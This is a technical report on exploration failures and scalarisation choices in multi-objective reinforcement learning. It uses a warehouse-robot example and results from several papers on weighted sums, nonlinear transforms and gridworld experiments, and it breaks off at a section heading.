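# Exploration failures in multi-objective reinforcement learning agents

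## Reinforcement learning with several objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Robot control, game playing, managing patients' treatment and running lifts all fit this pattern, and most research on them assumes that one number can capture everything the designer cares about. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that many tasks have several objectives. A traffic control system, for example, should keep delays short and throughput high, and an autonomous vehicle should save both time and fuel.

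Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the program a separate score for each objective. Designers who want to prioritise one objective, as they often do, can give it a larger weight in the total, use a nonlinear function of the scores, set a strict order of priority, or add extra rewards that guide learning (reward shaping). One such strict order is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which brings one objective up to a set level before it compares actions on the next. Developers of language models face the same choice when they train on several rewards at once with a method such as GRPO, which adds the rewards and then normalises the sum. Prioritising an objective sometimes makes the program worse at it, in some cases because the program stopped exploring too early.

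### Agents, rewards and values

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state s (a description of the current situation) and takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. With several objectives, the reward is a vector (a list with one number per objective). For example, a warehouse robot might have two objectives, delivering parcels and avoiding breakages. It might receive (1, 0) for a delivery, (0, −1) for a broken item and (0, 0) for any other step.

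The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task, such as a shift. A shift with eight deliveries and one breakage has the return (8, −1). Many methods discount rewards, which means multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Because chance can give the same policy different returns on different shifts, a policy's value is its expected return. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. With several objectives, values and Q-values are vectors too.

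With one objective, any two policies can be ranked by their values from a given starting point. Vector values often can't be ranked this way. A return of (8, −1) is clearly better than (6, −1), but the numbers alone don't determine whether (8, −1) is better than (6, 0).

### From several returns to one ranking

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Choosing among them requires a preference, which a utility function expresses by mapping each policy's vector of values to a single number. Any rule that maps the vector to a single number is called a scalarisation.

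The simplest utility function is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's return by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 and 1, the robot's returns of (8, −1) and (6, 0) score 7 and 6. If the weight on breakages is raised to 3, they score 5 and 6, and the order flips. The designer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives, because the sum of the weighted rewards equals the weighted sum of the returns. This turns the task into an ordinary single-objective problem that standard methods can solve.

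A weighted sum cannot represent every preference. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining equipment owner with three policies, which are to mine a site with only one mineral, a site with only another, or a site with some of both. If these yield, for example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) tonnes, the mixed site is on the Pareto front, and an owner with two kinds of client may well prefer it. But no pair of weights selects it, because with weights that add up to 1, the better of the two specialised sites always scores at least 5 and the mixed site always scores 4. A non-linear utility function, such as the smaller of the two amounts, ranks the mixed site first.

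When the utility function is curved, the utility of the total reward no longer equals the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a function that penalises distance from a target of (3, 3). An agent that collects (0, 3) and then (3, 0) hits the target exactly, for a utility of 0. Scoring the two rewards separately gives −1.515 each, or −3.03 in total. An agent that trains on the separately scored rewards is therefore solving a different problem from the one its designer intended.

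When returns are random, the designer must also decide whether to average them before or after applying the utility function. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter should maximise the utility of the average return, a criterion called scalarised expected returns (SER). If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts by itself, and the commuter should maximise the average utility of the returns, called expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two criteria always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum.

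When the utility function is nonlinear, maximizing the average utility of episodes can favor a different action from maximizing the utility of the average return. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three objectives, where utility is twice the first return minus the product of the other two. Action 1 yields (7, −1, −5) half the time and (7, −5, −1) the other half. Both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9, so the average utility is also 9. But the average outcome is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 14 − 9 = 5. Action 2 always yields (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7 on either criterion. Action 1 is therefore better for someone who cares about the utility of each episode, and action 2 is better for someone who cares about the long-run average return.

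### Two families of learning methods

Value-based methods learn Q-values and read the policy off them. The most familiar is Q-learning. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with what it has just observed, and moves the estimate part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, list the conditions under which such updates can be relied on. One is that the agent keeps updating every state-action pair, in principle infinitely often, so the guarantee no longer holds if the agent stops visiting some pairs.

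Vamplew and colleagues describe two changes that adapt Q-learning to several objectives. The agent stores one Q-value per objective and updates each with its own reward. It then finds the greedy action, the one that currently looks best, by applying the utility function to each action's whole vector. If the utility function is curved, the agent needs a further change because the best next action can depend on what it has already collected. For example, a miner with ten tonnes of one mineral may now need the other. The agent therefore adds the return so far and the time step to its description of the state, and judges each action on the return so far plus the discounted Q-vector. This enlarges the state space, which slows learning.

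Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (in a neural network, its connection weights), and after an action the agent shifts them. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the update for a single sampled action as:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(a)

The gradient term ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The baseline b is a reference level, often an estimate of the average reward. The update makes the action more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below. When b is the average, the difference r − b is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the average of those it is compared with. For a multi-objective agent, r can be the utility of a whole episode's return. Hayes and colleagues see this as a strength because policy-search methods,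 which include policy gradients, can directly optimise any utility function, including curved ones.

### Exploration and early mistakes

Agents of both kinds usually gather their own data, and they observe the reward only for the action they take. To find out whether another action is better, an agent has to try it and risk a lower reward now. This is called exploration, and three methods are common.

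An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Designers often start ε high and then lower it. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore object that when the agent explores, it is no more likely to try a promising alternative than a hopeless one.

Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on its estimated value:

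P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(a′)/T)

The temperature T sets how random the choice is, from nearly greedy at low T to nearly uniform at high T. The probabilities depend on the gaps between values relative to T. With two actions and T = 1, the agent picks the action with the lower estimated value about 27% of the time if the gap is 1, but less than once in 20,000 choices if the gap is 10. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes the Max-Boltzmann rule, which combines epsilon-greedy and softmax, and notes the extension of softmax to vector Q-values. An agent with vector values has to compare them before it can favour one action over another, so the utility function affects which actions the agent tries as well as which one it finally prefers.

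Policy-gradient training usually encourages exploration with an entropy bonus. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is largest when all actions are equally probable and zero when one action is certain. The designer adds a multiple of it to the quantity the agent maximises, so the agent loses the bonus if it commits to a single action. The bonus only works if it is large enough relative to the rewards.

An agent that explores too little can settle permanently on a worse action after early bad luck. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. An agent tries each once, then always chooses the action with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, B's only trial gives 0, and the agent chooses A from then on. More training does not help because all the new data concern A. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning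 and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyses a greedy learner that gets stuck with the same probability, after which its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The book attributes the failure to partial feedback, since the greedy rule would be sound if the learner saw the reward of every action in each round.

Policy-gradient agents can also settle on a worse action without ever ruling out the better one. Chung and colleagues trained agents on two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, and set the baseline to −1. The worthless action's reward minus the baseline is 0 − (−1) = +1, so each time the agent takes that action, it becomes more likely to take it again. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worthless action, from the smallest step size to the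 largest.

That baseline was a poor choice, and any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure in this small problem. But in a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs settled on the 0.7 action even with the baseline that minimises the noise in the updates. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the coupling of sampling and learning, in which a bad update produces a worse policy, which then gathers worse data for the next update. They prove that their method converges on the best action if every action keeps a large enough probability of being sampled. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a related condition based on the committal rate, the speed at which an action's probability approaches 1 when the agent samples nothing else. A method that learns from its own samples can succeed only if this rate is low for poor actions.

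This report uses "exploration collapse" as a general name for failures in which the agent stops trying actions before it has tried them enough to learn which are good.

### Objectives that doing nothing satisfies

An exploration collapse shows up differently depending on the objective. If the warehouse robot stands still for the whole shift, it follows the null policy and its return is (0, 0), which is a perfect score for breakages but the worst possible score for deliveries. An agent can avoid breakages by doing nothing, but delivering parcels or repairing a machine takes skilled action, often many correct steps before any reward arrives.

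The same divide appears in real applications. A doctor who prescribes nothing avoids causing side effects but fails to cure patients. Hayes and colleagues explain that higher power output in a wind farm increases fatigue loads on the turbines. A controller could therefore reduce wear on them simply by generating little power. The wording of an objective can be misleading. "Avoid floods" sounds much like "avoid breakages", but a reservoir with its gates shut keeps filling, so the controller has to release water early enough to prevent a flood. Objectives should therefore be classified by the return that the null policy earns on them.

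If the designer prioritises avoiding breakages, a robot that delivers nothing can still get the highest possible return on that objective, and only its delivery return is low. If the designer prioritises deliveries, a robot that stops exploring before it has learned to deliver will do badly on the prioritised objective itself.

Suppose a designer trains the robot with equal weights and gets an average return of (8, −1) per shift. The depot needs more parcels moved, so the designer multiplies the weight on deliveries by ten and trains a new robot from scratch for the same number of shifts. The new robot delivers three parcels per shift and breaks nothing.

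The new policy is not optimal under the new weights, by which it scores 30 and the old policy scores 10 × 8 − 1 = 79. More generally, increasing only the weight on deliveries cannot reduce the average delivery return of an optimal policy. Let D and B be the average delivery and breakage returns of a policy that is optimal under equal weights, and D′ and B′ those of a policy that is optimal under the new weights. Because the warehouse and the available actions are the same, D + B ≥ D′ + B′ and 10D′ + B′ ≥ 10D + B. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives D′ ≥ D. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for an outcome need not double the outcome. That would explain a robot that still delivers eight parcels, but this one delivers fewer than half as many, even though the reward for each delivery is ten times as large.

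## Checking that the prioritised objective is learned less, and sorting the cases

The depot's designer should check that the drop from eight deliveries per shift to three is real, and then find out whether the weights or the learning method caused it, before changing either.

### Measuring each objective separately

The training program should record each objective's return separately, before applying any weight, threshold or transform. If it records only the combined score, the failure can look like progress. At the depot, the second robot has a combined score of 30, compared with 7 for the first, but makes fewer than half as many deliveries.

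The designer can then run a weight sweep by training new agents at several weights on deliveries, for example 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, with the other weights and all other settings fixed, and plotting the average delivery return against the weight. If every agent were optimal, the line would never go down, as the depot inequalities showed. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves a matching result for a system that monitors several remote sources, where each transmission has a cost. It also proves that the optimal policy's transmission cost changes only in steps as the weight on that cost rises, because one policy stays optimal over a range of weights until another becomes better. Flat stretches are therefore normal, but a drop means that at least one agent is not optimal for its weights.

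This guarantee covers only weighted sums, and only the return that the agents are trained to maximise. If they maximise discounted returns and the designer plots undiscounted ones, even optimal policies can produce a drop. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting the undiscounted return when discounting is a setting of the algorithm and not part of the task. Plotting both returns is safest.

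A rising line doesn't prove that the agents have learned well, because deliveries could rise from two to three when nine are possible. Baselines give the plot a scale:

- A random agent, which picks every action with equal probability, shows what the robot achieves without learning.
- The null policy shows what it achieves by standing still.
- An agent trained on deliveries alone, with the same number of steps and equally careful tuning, shows what the method can reach when no other objective competes.

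Suppose these deliver 0.5, 0 and 9 parcels. Patterson and colleagues describe rescaling returns by subtracting the worst return and dividing by the gap between the best and the worst. With the null policy as the worst and the deliveries-only agent as the best, the first robot scores 8/9 = 0.89 and the second 3/9 = 0.33. Another agent could score above 1, because the deliveries-only agent is itself learned and may not deliver as many parcels as possible.

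If the deliveries-only agent also delivers just three parcels, competition from the breakage objective can't explain the poor result. The task may be too hard for the method, or the training too short. An agent that delivers fewer parcels than the random agent has probably learned to avoid actions that sometimes lead to a delivery.

### Repeating the runs and choosing when to measure

Two agents with identical settings can perform very differently because their initial networks and random choices differ. A number called the seed controls this randomness. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 deep Q-network agents, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, on mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. Most finished with a return of about −450 and some with about −250. The average, −425, was typical of neither group. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports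 that ten runs of the same algorithm, split into two groups of five, can give average learning curves that seem to come from different distributions. Training one robot per weight is therefore not enough to establish a drop.

Detecting rare collapses takes even more runs. On another small task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such run in ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, although 30 were enough in their example to estimate the average accurately. If 30% of runs collapse, nine runs are enough for the same 95% chance.

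The designer should plot every run as a separate point, because an average of four deliveries could mean that all the robots deliver four or that half deliver eight and half stand still. Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs. That is a poor choice here because it can leave out the collapsed runs. Patterson and colleagues saw some agents get stuck in a corner in every episode, and they argue that removing such agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings.

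The designer should also report performance during training separately from performance at the end. Suppose both robots eventually deliver eight parcels, but the one with the larger weight takes three times as long to get there. Its average over training is lower even though its final policy is just as good. If a robot's learning curve is still rising when training stops, it needs a longer run before the designer calls it a failure. A robot that reached eight deliveries and then fell back to three has a different problem, which the final figure alone would not show. Patterson and colleagues suggest averaging the last 10% of the learning curve to describe where an agent levels off.

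Random exploration can lower the returns recorded during training. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, periodically switched exploration off for one episode to measure the policy, then resumed training. But removing randomness doesn't always help. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared agents with and without it, using four seeds per experiment. In small versions of the video games Breakout and Space Invaders, random actions took deep Q-network agents off good paths, and the agents did well without them. On a simulated running robot, a policy-gradient agent did poorly when it always took its average action, probably because it soon reached unfamiliar states. The designer should measure the policy with and without randomness and label each result.

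The limit on episode length also affects measured performance. When Patterson and colleagues shortened the limit on mountain car, the same algorithm appeared better and more consistent, because the shorter limit cut off the worst episodes.

### Three possible causes

Once the designer has confirmed that the agent does badly on the prioritised objective, there are three main explanations.

In a **specification fault**, the chosen scalarisation favours the observed behaviour. If the penalty for a breakage equals the reward for a delivery, and the robot breaks more items than it delivers, standing still scores higher. Improving the learning method won't help, since a better learner would find this null policy more reliably. The designer has to change the weights or the form of the scalarisation.

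In an **exploration failure**, a policy with a better score exists, but the agent didn't try the actions that policy requires. The robot may have stopped approaching the shelves after a few early breakages, before it had learned to grip a parcel.

In an **update failure**, the agent tried the right actions but did not learn from them. The robot may have completed several good shifts during training without becoming any more likely to repeat them.

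Exploration and update failures can make each other worse, but Berseth separates them by comparing the learned policy's performance with that of the best episodes the agent generated.

All three explanations assume that the rest of the system works. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists simulator bugs, faulty observations, mishandled episode endings and weak baselines among the common causes of failed projects. As a simple check, the designer can run a hand-written policy and count its results directly. If the policy delivers eight parcels but the log records three, the fault is in the measurement.

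### The score comparison test

The designer can often identify a specification fault without further training, using a reference policy that does what the designer wants. This could be a hand-written controller, a human operator, the deliveries-only agent or an agent from elsewhere in the sweep. The designer measures the reference policy's return on each objective, applies the scalarisation used in training, and compares the score with the learned policy's.

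Suppose the reference policy is clumsy but productive, with eight deliveries and 20 breakages, while the trained robot has learned the null policy.

| Weights (deliveries, breakages) | Reference policy (8, −20) | Null policy (0, 0) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 80 − 20 = 60 | 0 | Learning failed |
| (2.5, 1) | 20 − 20 = 0 | 0 | Tie |
| (1, 1) | 8 − 20 = −12 | 0 | Specification at fault |

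With weights of (10, 1), the robot failed to find a policy that is demonstrably better than the one it learned. Standing still was the right choice with weights of (1, 1), so a designer who wants the reference behaviour has chosen the wrong weights. The diagnosis changes from wrong weights to failed exploration as the delivery weight rises past 2.5.

A single reference policy that scores higher than the learned policy proves that the learned policy isn't optimal, but one that scores lower proves only that the scalarisation ranks that particular policy below the learned one. For example, a more careful robot with a return of (6, −2) would score 4 under weights of (1, 1) and beat the null policy, so this would be a learning failure after all. The designer should therefore try several reference policies before blaming the weights alone.

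A weight sweep provides many agents for comparison without further training. The designer can score every agent in the sweep under every set of weights. If an agent trained with other weights outscores the agent trained for a given set, the latter has not learned its task properly. The second depot robot fails this test because the first outscores it under the second robot's own weights.

The comparison must use the same discounting, episode limit and added rewards as training, since these affect which policy scores best. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties add up to 9.98 over 60 steps and 10.00 over 100, so an agent gains almost nothing by finishing 40 steps early. A designer who compared the undiscounted totals of 60 and 100 would expect the agent to finish sooner and might wrongly blame the learning method when it didn't. When returns are random, the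 designer also needs enough episodes to be sure which score is higher, especially when the scores are close.

### Agents that were right to do nothing

Nguyen gives a real example of a specification that favours the null policy. He trained deep Q-network agents on a version of mountain car with three objectives. The car receives −1 on the first objective for every time step, −1 on the second whenever it accelerates backwards, and −1 on the third whenever it accelerates forwards. It can also take a null action, which uses no throttle. An episode ends when the car escapes or after 100 steps.

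Nguyen tried six sets of weights for time, backward acceleration and forward acceleration, in that order. Three of them, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1), gave time no weight. With each of these, the agent learned to always choose the null action, so the car stayed in the valley.

The null policy's return is (−100, 0, 0), which scores 0 under each of these weights. The car fails only on time, which the weights ignore. No reward in this task is positive, so the null policy is optimal and more exploration could not have found a higher score. It isn't always the only optimal policy, since a car that only accelerates forwards also scores 0 with weights of (0, 1, 0).

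If time had a weight, the same behaviour could be a failure to learn, perhaps because penalties deterred the agent's early attempts to escape. For example, with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and no discounting, the null policy scores −50, but a car that escaped in 60 steps with 20 backward accelerations would score −40. Nguyen concludes that agents may learn the null policy if the weight on time is too low. His experiment doesn't show how low, because the smallest positive weight he gave time was 0.5.

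### Trade-offs that no weights select

A specification can also be at fault when the agents do something useful. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared methods for finding a range of trade-offs. In their first task, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses among treasures worth more the farther away they are. It receives the treasure's value on one objective and −1 per step on the other. The Pareto front has ten points and is concave, meaning the intermediate trade-offs lie below the straight line between the two extremes.

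Shah and Jeewa trained Q-learning agents with 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Each agent trained for 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, while its exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.1. They tested the learned policies every 1,000 steps and averaged the results over ten seeds.

With a weighted sum, the 11 settings produced only two solutions. These were the nearest treasure, with a discounted return of (1, −1), and the most distant, with (18.61, −8.64). The agents missed the other eight points on the front, including (1.62, −2.709), (1.96, −4.095), (6.78, −7.46) and (13.71, −8.33).

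The score comparison test shows why. If the weight on treasure is w and the weight on time is 1 − w, the nearest treasure scores 2w − 1 and the most distant scores 27.25w − 8.64. These scores are equal when w is about 0.30, so the nearest treasure scores highest at the four settings from 0 to 0.3, and the most distant scores highest at the seven from 0.4 to 1. No intermediate solution scores highest at any setting. At equal weights, for example, (13.71, −8.33) scores 2.69 and the most distant treasure scores 4.99. Perfect learning would have produced the same two solutions, so a designer who wants an intermediate one needs a different kind of scalarisation. The treasure return also never falls as the weight on treasure rises, as the theory of weight sweeps predicts.

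Nguyen found the same problem in a smaller version of the task, with undiscounted returns for treasure and time of (1, −3), (26.25, −5) and (100, −7). The middle treasure beats the nearest only if the weight on treasure is more than 0.079 times the weight on time. It beats the most distant only if that ratio is below 0.027, so no weights satisfy both conditions.

The missing solutions are obvious from a count but barely show in a single summary score. Shah and Jeewa measured hypervolume, the area between the solutions found and a fixed, poor reference point. The weighted-sum agents scored 777.66, against 801.84 for the complete front, so they achieved 97% of the maximum with two of the ten solutions. Their score was this high because the reference point, (0, −50), was so far away that the most distant treasure alone covers 18.61 × 41.36, or about 770.

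They also tested Chebyshev scalarisation, which chooses the action whose largest weighted distance from an ideal point is smallest. It can select points on a concave front, but it ended with only three solutions. We can't tell from the count whether only those three were best under the 11 settings or the agents failed to learn others that were. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once and needs no weights, found nine of the ten and missed only (6.78, −7.46).

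Shah and Jeewa were concerned that agents using scalarisation often found solutions during training and later lost them. They suggested that scalarisation may be biased towards certain regions. For the weighted sum, at least, some of this loss could be a sign of successful learning, because an agent that finds an intermediate treasure before it learns the policy its weights favour should abandon that treasure.

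Shah and Jeewa's second task, Four-Room, is harder to interpret. The agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal, and each kind is a separate objective. They used 64 weight settings and trained for 800,000 steps. This time the weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation. They report 14 and 11 solutions respectively in the text, but 12 and 9 in the results table. The true Pareto front is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states. Without a reference policy, we cannot tell whether the weights ruled out the missing trade-offs or the agents failed to learn them. Scoring every learned policy under each of the 64 settings would at least identify any agent whose policy scores lower on its own training weights than another agent's policy does.

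## Choosing a utility function: curved transforms of rewards and values

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. At equal weights, a depot robot that delivers 30 parcels and breaks 25 items scores 5, the same as one that delivers 5 and breaks nothing. A designer who finds the first robot unacceptable can apply a curved transform to each objective before adding the results.

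The transform is usually concave, so its slope falls as the value rises. A loss then lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the tenth delivery adds less than the first. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) chose concave transforms because people also avoid losses more strongly than they seek gains. They also did not want to set a threshold for each objective, since the right level may be unknown in advance.

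### Five transforms and their slopes

Smith and colleagues compared an existing transform, MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), with four of their own. These are ELA (exponential loss aversion), LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion), SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) and SEBA (squared error based alignment). In each case, the agent transforms the value x of every objective and adds the results.

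| Transform | Formula | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0 | Slope at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −e^(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) | 21.1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) if x > 0, otherwise 1 − e^(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| SEBA, performance objectives | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SEBA, alignment objectives | −x², for x ≤ 0 only | 6 | 0 | none |

The utility function's slope shows how much a small improvement counts. Under ELA, it counts about 400 times as much at −3 as at +3. The ratio is about 80 under SFELLA and 20 under LELA. MORE and ELA differ only by a constant, so they rank actions identically.

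SEBA treats its two types of objective differently. Performance objectives measure progress on the task, while alignment objectives measure harm or unwanted side effects and have a best possible value of zero.

A designer can also use a curve to prioritize one objective. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) does this with C-MORE, which subtracts a target c from the objective's value before applying MORE. With c = 5, the slope at zero is e^5 (about 148) instead of 1, and the slope falls to 1 when the value reaches 5. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) found that MORE with built-in thresholds performed adequately in every case they tested, while the weighted sum's performance depended strongly on the exact reward values.

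### How a curve can make doing nothing look best

ELA never exceeds 1, however large the gain, but it has no lower limit. Suppose an action produces a gain on one objective and a loss of L on the other. Its total utility is less than 1 + (1 − e^L), which is negative once L passes ln 2, or about 0.69. The null policy scores 0 if it leaves both objectives at zero, so no gain on one objective can make up for a loss of 0.7 on the other.

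SFELLA has no upper limit, so in principle a large enough gain can always make up for a loss. A loss of 1 requires a gain of about 4.6, which is reasonable. But a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 190 million, so in practice SFELLA also rules out actions that cause losses of that size.

Small losses add up when there are many objectives. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas warned that with dozens of objectives, a strict rule that protects the worst-off objective would usually favour taking no action. They hoped a softer curve would permit more action. ELA helps only to a limited extent. If an action lowers ten objectives by 0.1 each, their combined utility is −1.05, and no gain on the remaining objective can outweigh it. Under SFELLA, a gain of about 1.9 is enough to outweigh the same losses.

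Chance also affects utility, and its effect depends on whether the agent applies the curve before or after averaging the outcomes. For an even gamble between +1 and −1, an agent following the ESR criterion applies ELA to each outcome first. This gives utilities of 0.63 and −1.72, which average −0.54, the same utility as a certain loss of 0.43. Under SER, the agent averages the outcomes first and gets 0, and ELA of 0 is 0.

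An agent that transforms outcomes before averaging them will therefore avoid uncertain actions, even some with a positive average. The designer may want this in the finished policy, but it can hinder learning. A robot that has just started to grip parcels succeeds and fails unpredictably, so gripping looks worse than standing still until the robot becomes more reliable, which takes practice.

Smith and colleagues applied their transforms to Q-values, which are already averages, so randomness alone did not count against an action in their experiments. A poor early estimate still could. If a few bad attempts lower an action's estimated value on one objective to −3, ELA turns that into −19.1. An agent using softmax selection on the transformed values at a temperature of 1 would then almost never try the action again. In their gridworlds, they avoided this problem by applying softmax to a score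 based on how many other actions each action beat. The curve could change the ranking, but the size of the gaps between transformed values had no effect.

Transforming each reward as it arrives changes the task, as the earlier example with a target of (3, 3) showed. Under ELA, three rewards of −1 have a total utility of −5.2 when transformed separately and −19.1 when added before the transform. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no reward based only on the current step can reproduce the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic).

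*AETDICE* (2026) combines the two places for a curve, applying one function to each episode's return and another after averaging across episodes. In one test, a simulated walking robot collapsed when the method over-optimized a utility function that was concave in one objective and convex in the other. Adding a separate utility for safety prevented the collapse. The method learns from data collected beforehand, so poor exploration during training cannot explain the failure.

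### Results in four gridworlds

Smith and colleagues tested the transforms on four small grids. In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles but may drop one if it carries both at once, and dropped bottles break. In Unbreakable Bottles, it can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, it can take a short route through doors that it should close behind it. In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest push traps the box in a corner.

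The primary objective gives −1 per step and either 25 for each bottle delivered or 50 for reaching the goal. The alignment objective penalises dropped bottles, open doors and a displaced box. A separate performance score, which the agents never receive, combines the primary return with larger penalties for damage left at the end.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for 100 test episodes. Smith and colleagues repeated every condition 100 times. They compared the curves with an equally weighted sum and with thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO), which put the alignment objective first. The table gives the average performance score during training, then in the test episodes.

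| Task | Weighted sum | SFELLA | TLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.48, then 27.42 | 6.54, then 36.00 | 1.81, then 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.76, then 43.70 | 27.99, then 43.64 | 27.09, then 43.63 |
| Doors | −0.47, then 25.00 | 4.38, then 43.00 | 3.87, then 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97, then −4.00 | −10.29, then 4.36 | 10.76, then 40.00 |

SFELLA did better than TLO during training on three of the four tasks. The largest gap was in Breakable Bottles, where TLO agents sometimes stalled, but both methods ended at 36, so SFELLA's advantage was that it learned faster. In the fourth task, Sokoban, SFELLA did much worse than TLO both during and after training.

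SFELLA's advantage over the weighted sum in Doors has a different cause. The final scores are consistent with primary and alignment returns of (45, −1) for an agent that leaves the doors open and (43, 0) for one that closes them. The weighted sum is 44 for leaving the doors open and 43 for closing them, so leaving them open is optimal under that utility function. Under SFELLA, the corresponding utilities are ln 46 + 1 − e = 2.11 and ln 44 = 3.78, so closing the doors is optimal. The weighted-sum agents therefore had a specification fault.

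In Sokoban, SFELLA's final average of 4.36 combines two different results. It is exactly the average of 19 runs scoring 40, the score for the good solution, and 81 runs scoring −4, the score for the bad one. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the alignment reward by ten, the average rose to 40. The original alignment reward was probably too small, but that alone doesn't explain why some runs succeeded without the change. The two solutions may have had nearly equal utility, or chance during exploration may have decided which one an agent learned. Calculating both solutions' utility under SFELLA would help separate these explanations.

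ELA did worse than SFELLA during training on every task except Sokoban. It scored 4.08 in Breakable Bottles, 16.35 in Unbreakable Bottles, −9.33 in Doors and 5.28 in Sokoban. One likely reason is that ELA is almost flat at high values. In 64-bit arithmetic, it maps returns of 43 and 45 to the same number, so an agent gains nothing by finishing two steps sooner. This flatness may have helped in Sokoban, because the agent also had little to gain from the quick, damaging push.

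### What happened when the rewards changed scale

A curve's effect depends on the units of its input. If a designer multiplies a reward by ten before applying ELA, a loss of 0.3 becomes a loss of 3, and the slope rises from 1.35 to 20.1. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA mainly for values between −3 and 3, but returns in their gridworlds exceeded 40.

To test sensitivity to scale, they multiplied either the primary or the alignment reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and trained new agents on four tasks, giving 16 comparisons for each reward. When they rescaled the primary reward, SFELLA did significantly better than TLO during training in ten cases and significantly worse in five. When they rescaled the alignment reward, it did significantly better in six and worse in two according to their results table, but five and two according to their text.

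They had predicted that SFELLA's advantage would be largest when the rewards changed scale, and concluded that the results did not support this. Two of the results show how a larger reward can backfire under a curve:

- **A larger alignment reward.** In Unbreakable Bottles, multiplying it by 100 lowered SFELLA's average training score from 27.99 to 18.67, while the weighted sum fell only from 28.76 to 27.42. SFELLA turns an expected alignment loss of 10 into about −22,000, while even a primary return of 50 is worth less than 4. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a penalty is excessive in a task where the agent can undo its mistakes.
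- **A larger primary reward.** In the same task, multiplying it by 100 lowered SFELLA's final score from 43.64 to 33.23. The weighted sum stayed at 43.70. SFELLA's average during training barely changed, at 27.85, so the problem appeared mainly in the test episodes. The combined score doesn't show whether the agents delivered fewer bottles, took longer or left more on the ground.

The second result is closest to the failure at the depot, because the agents did worse after the designer increased the primary reward. We would need the separate returns and the individual runs to tell whether they did worse on the primary objective itself.

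### Why SEBA failed

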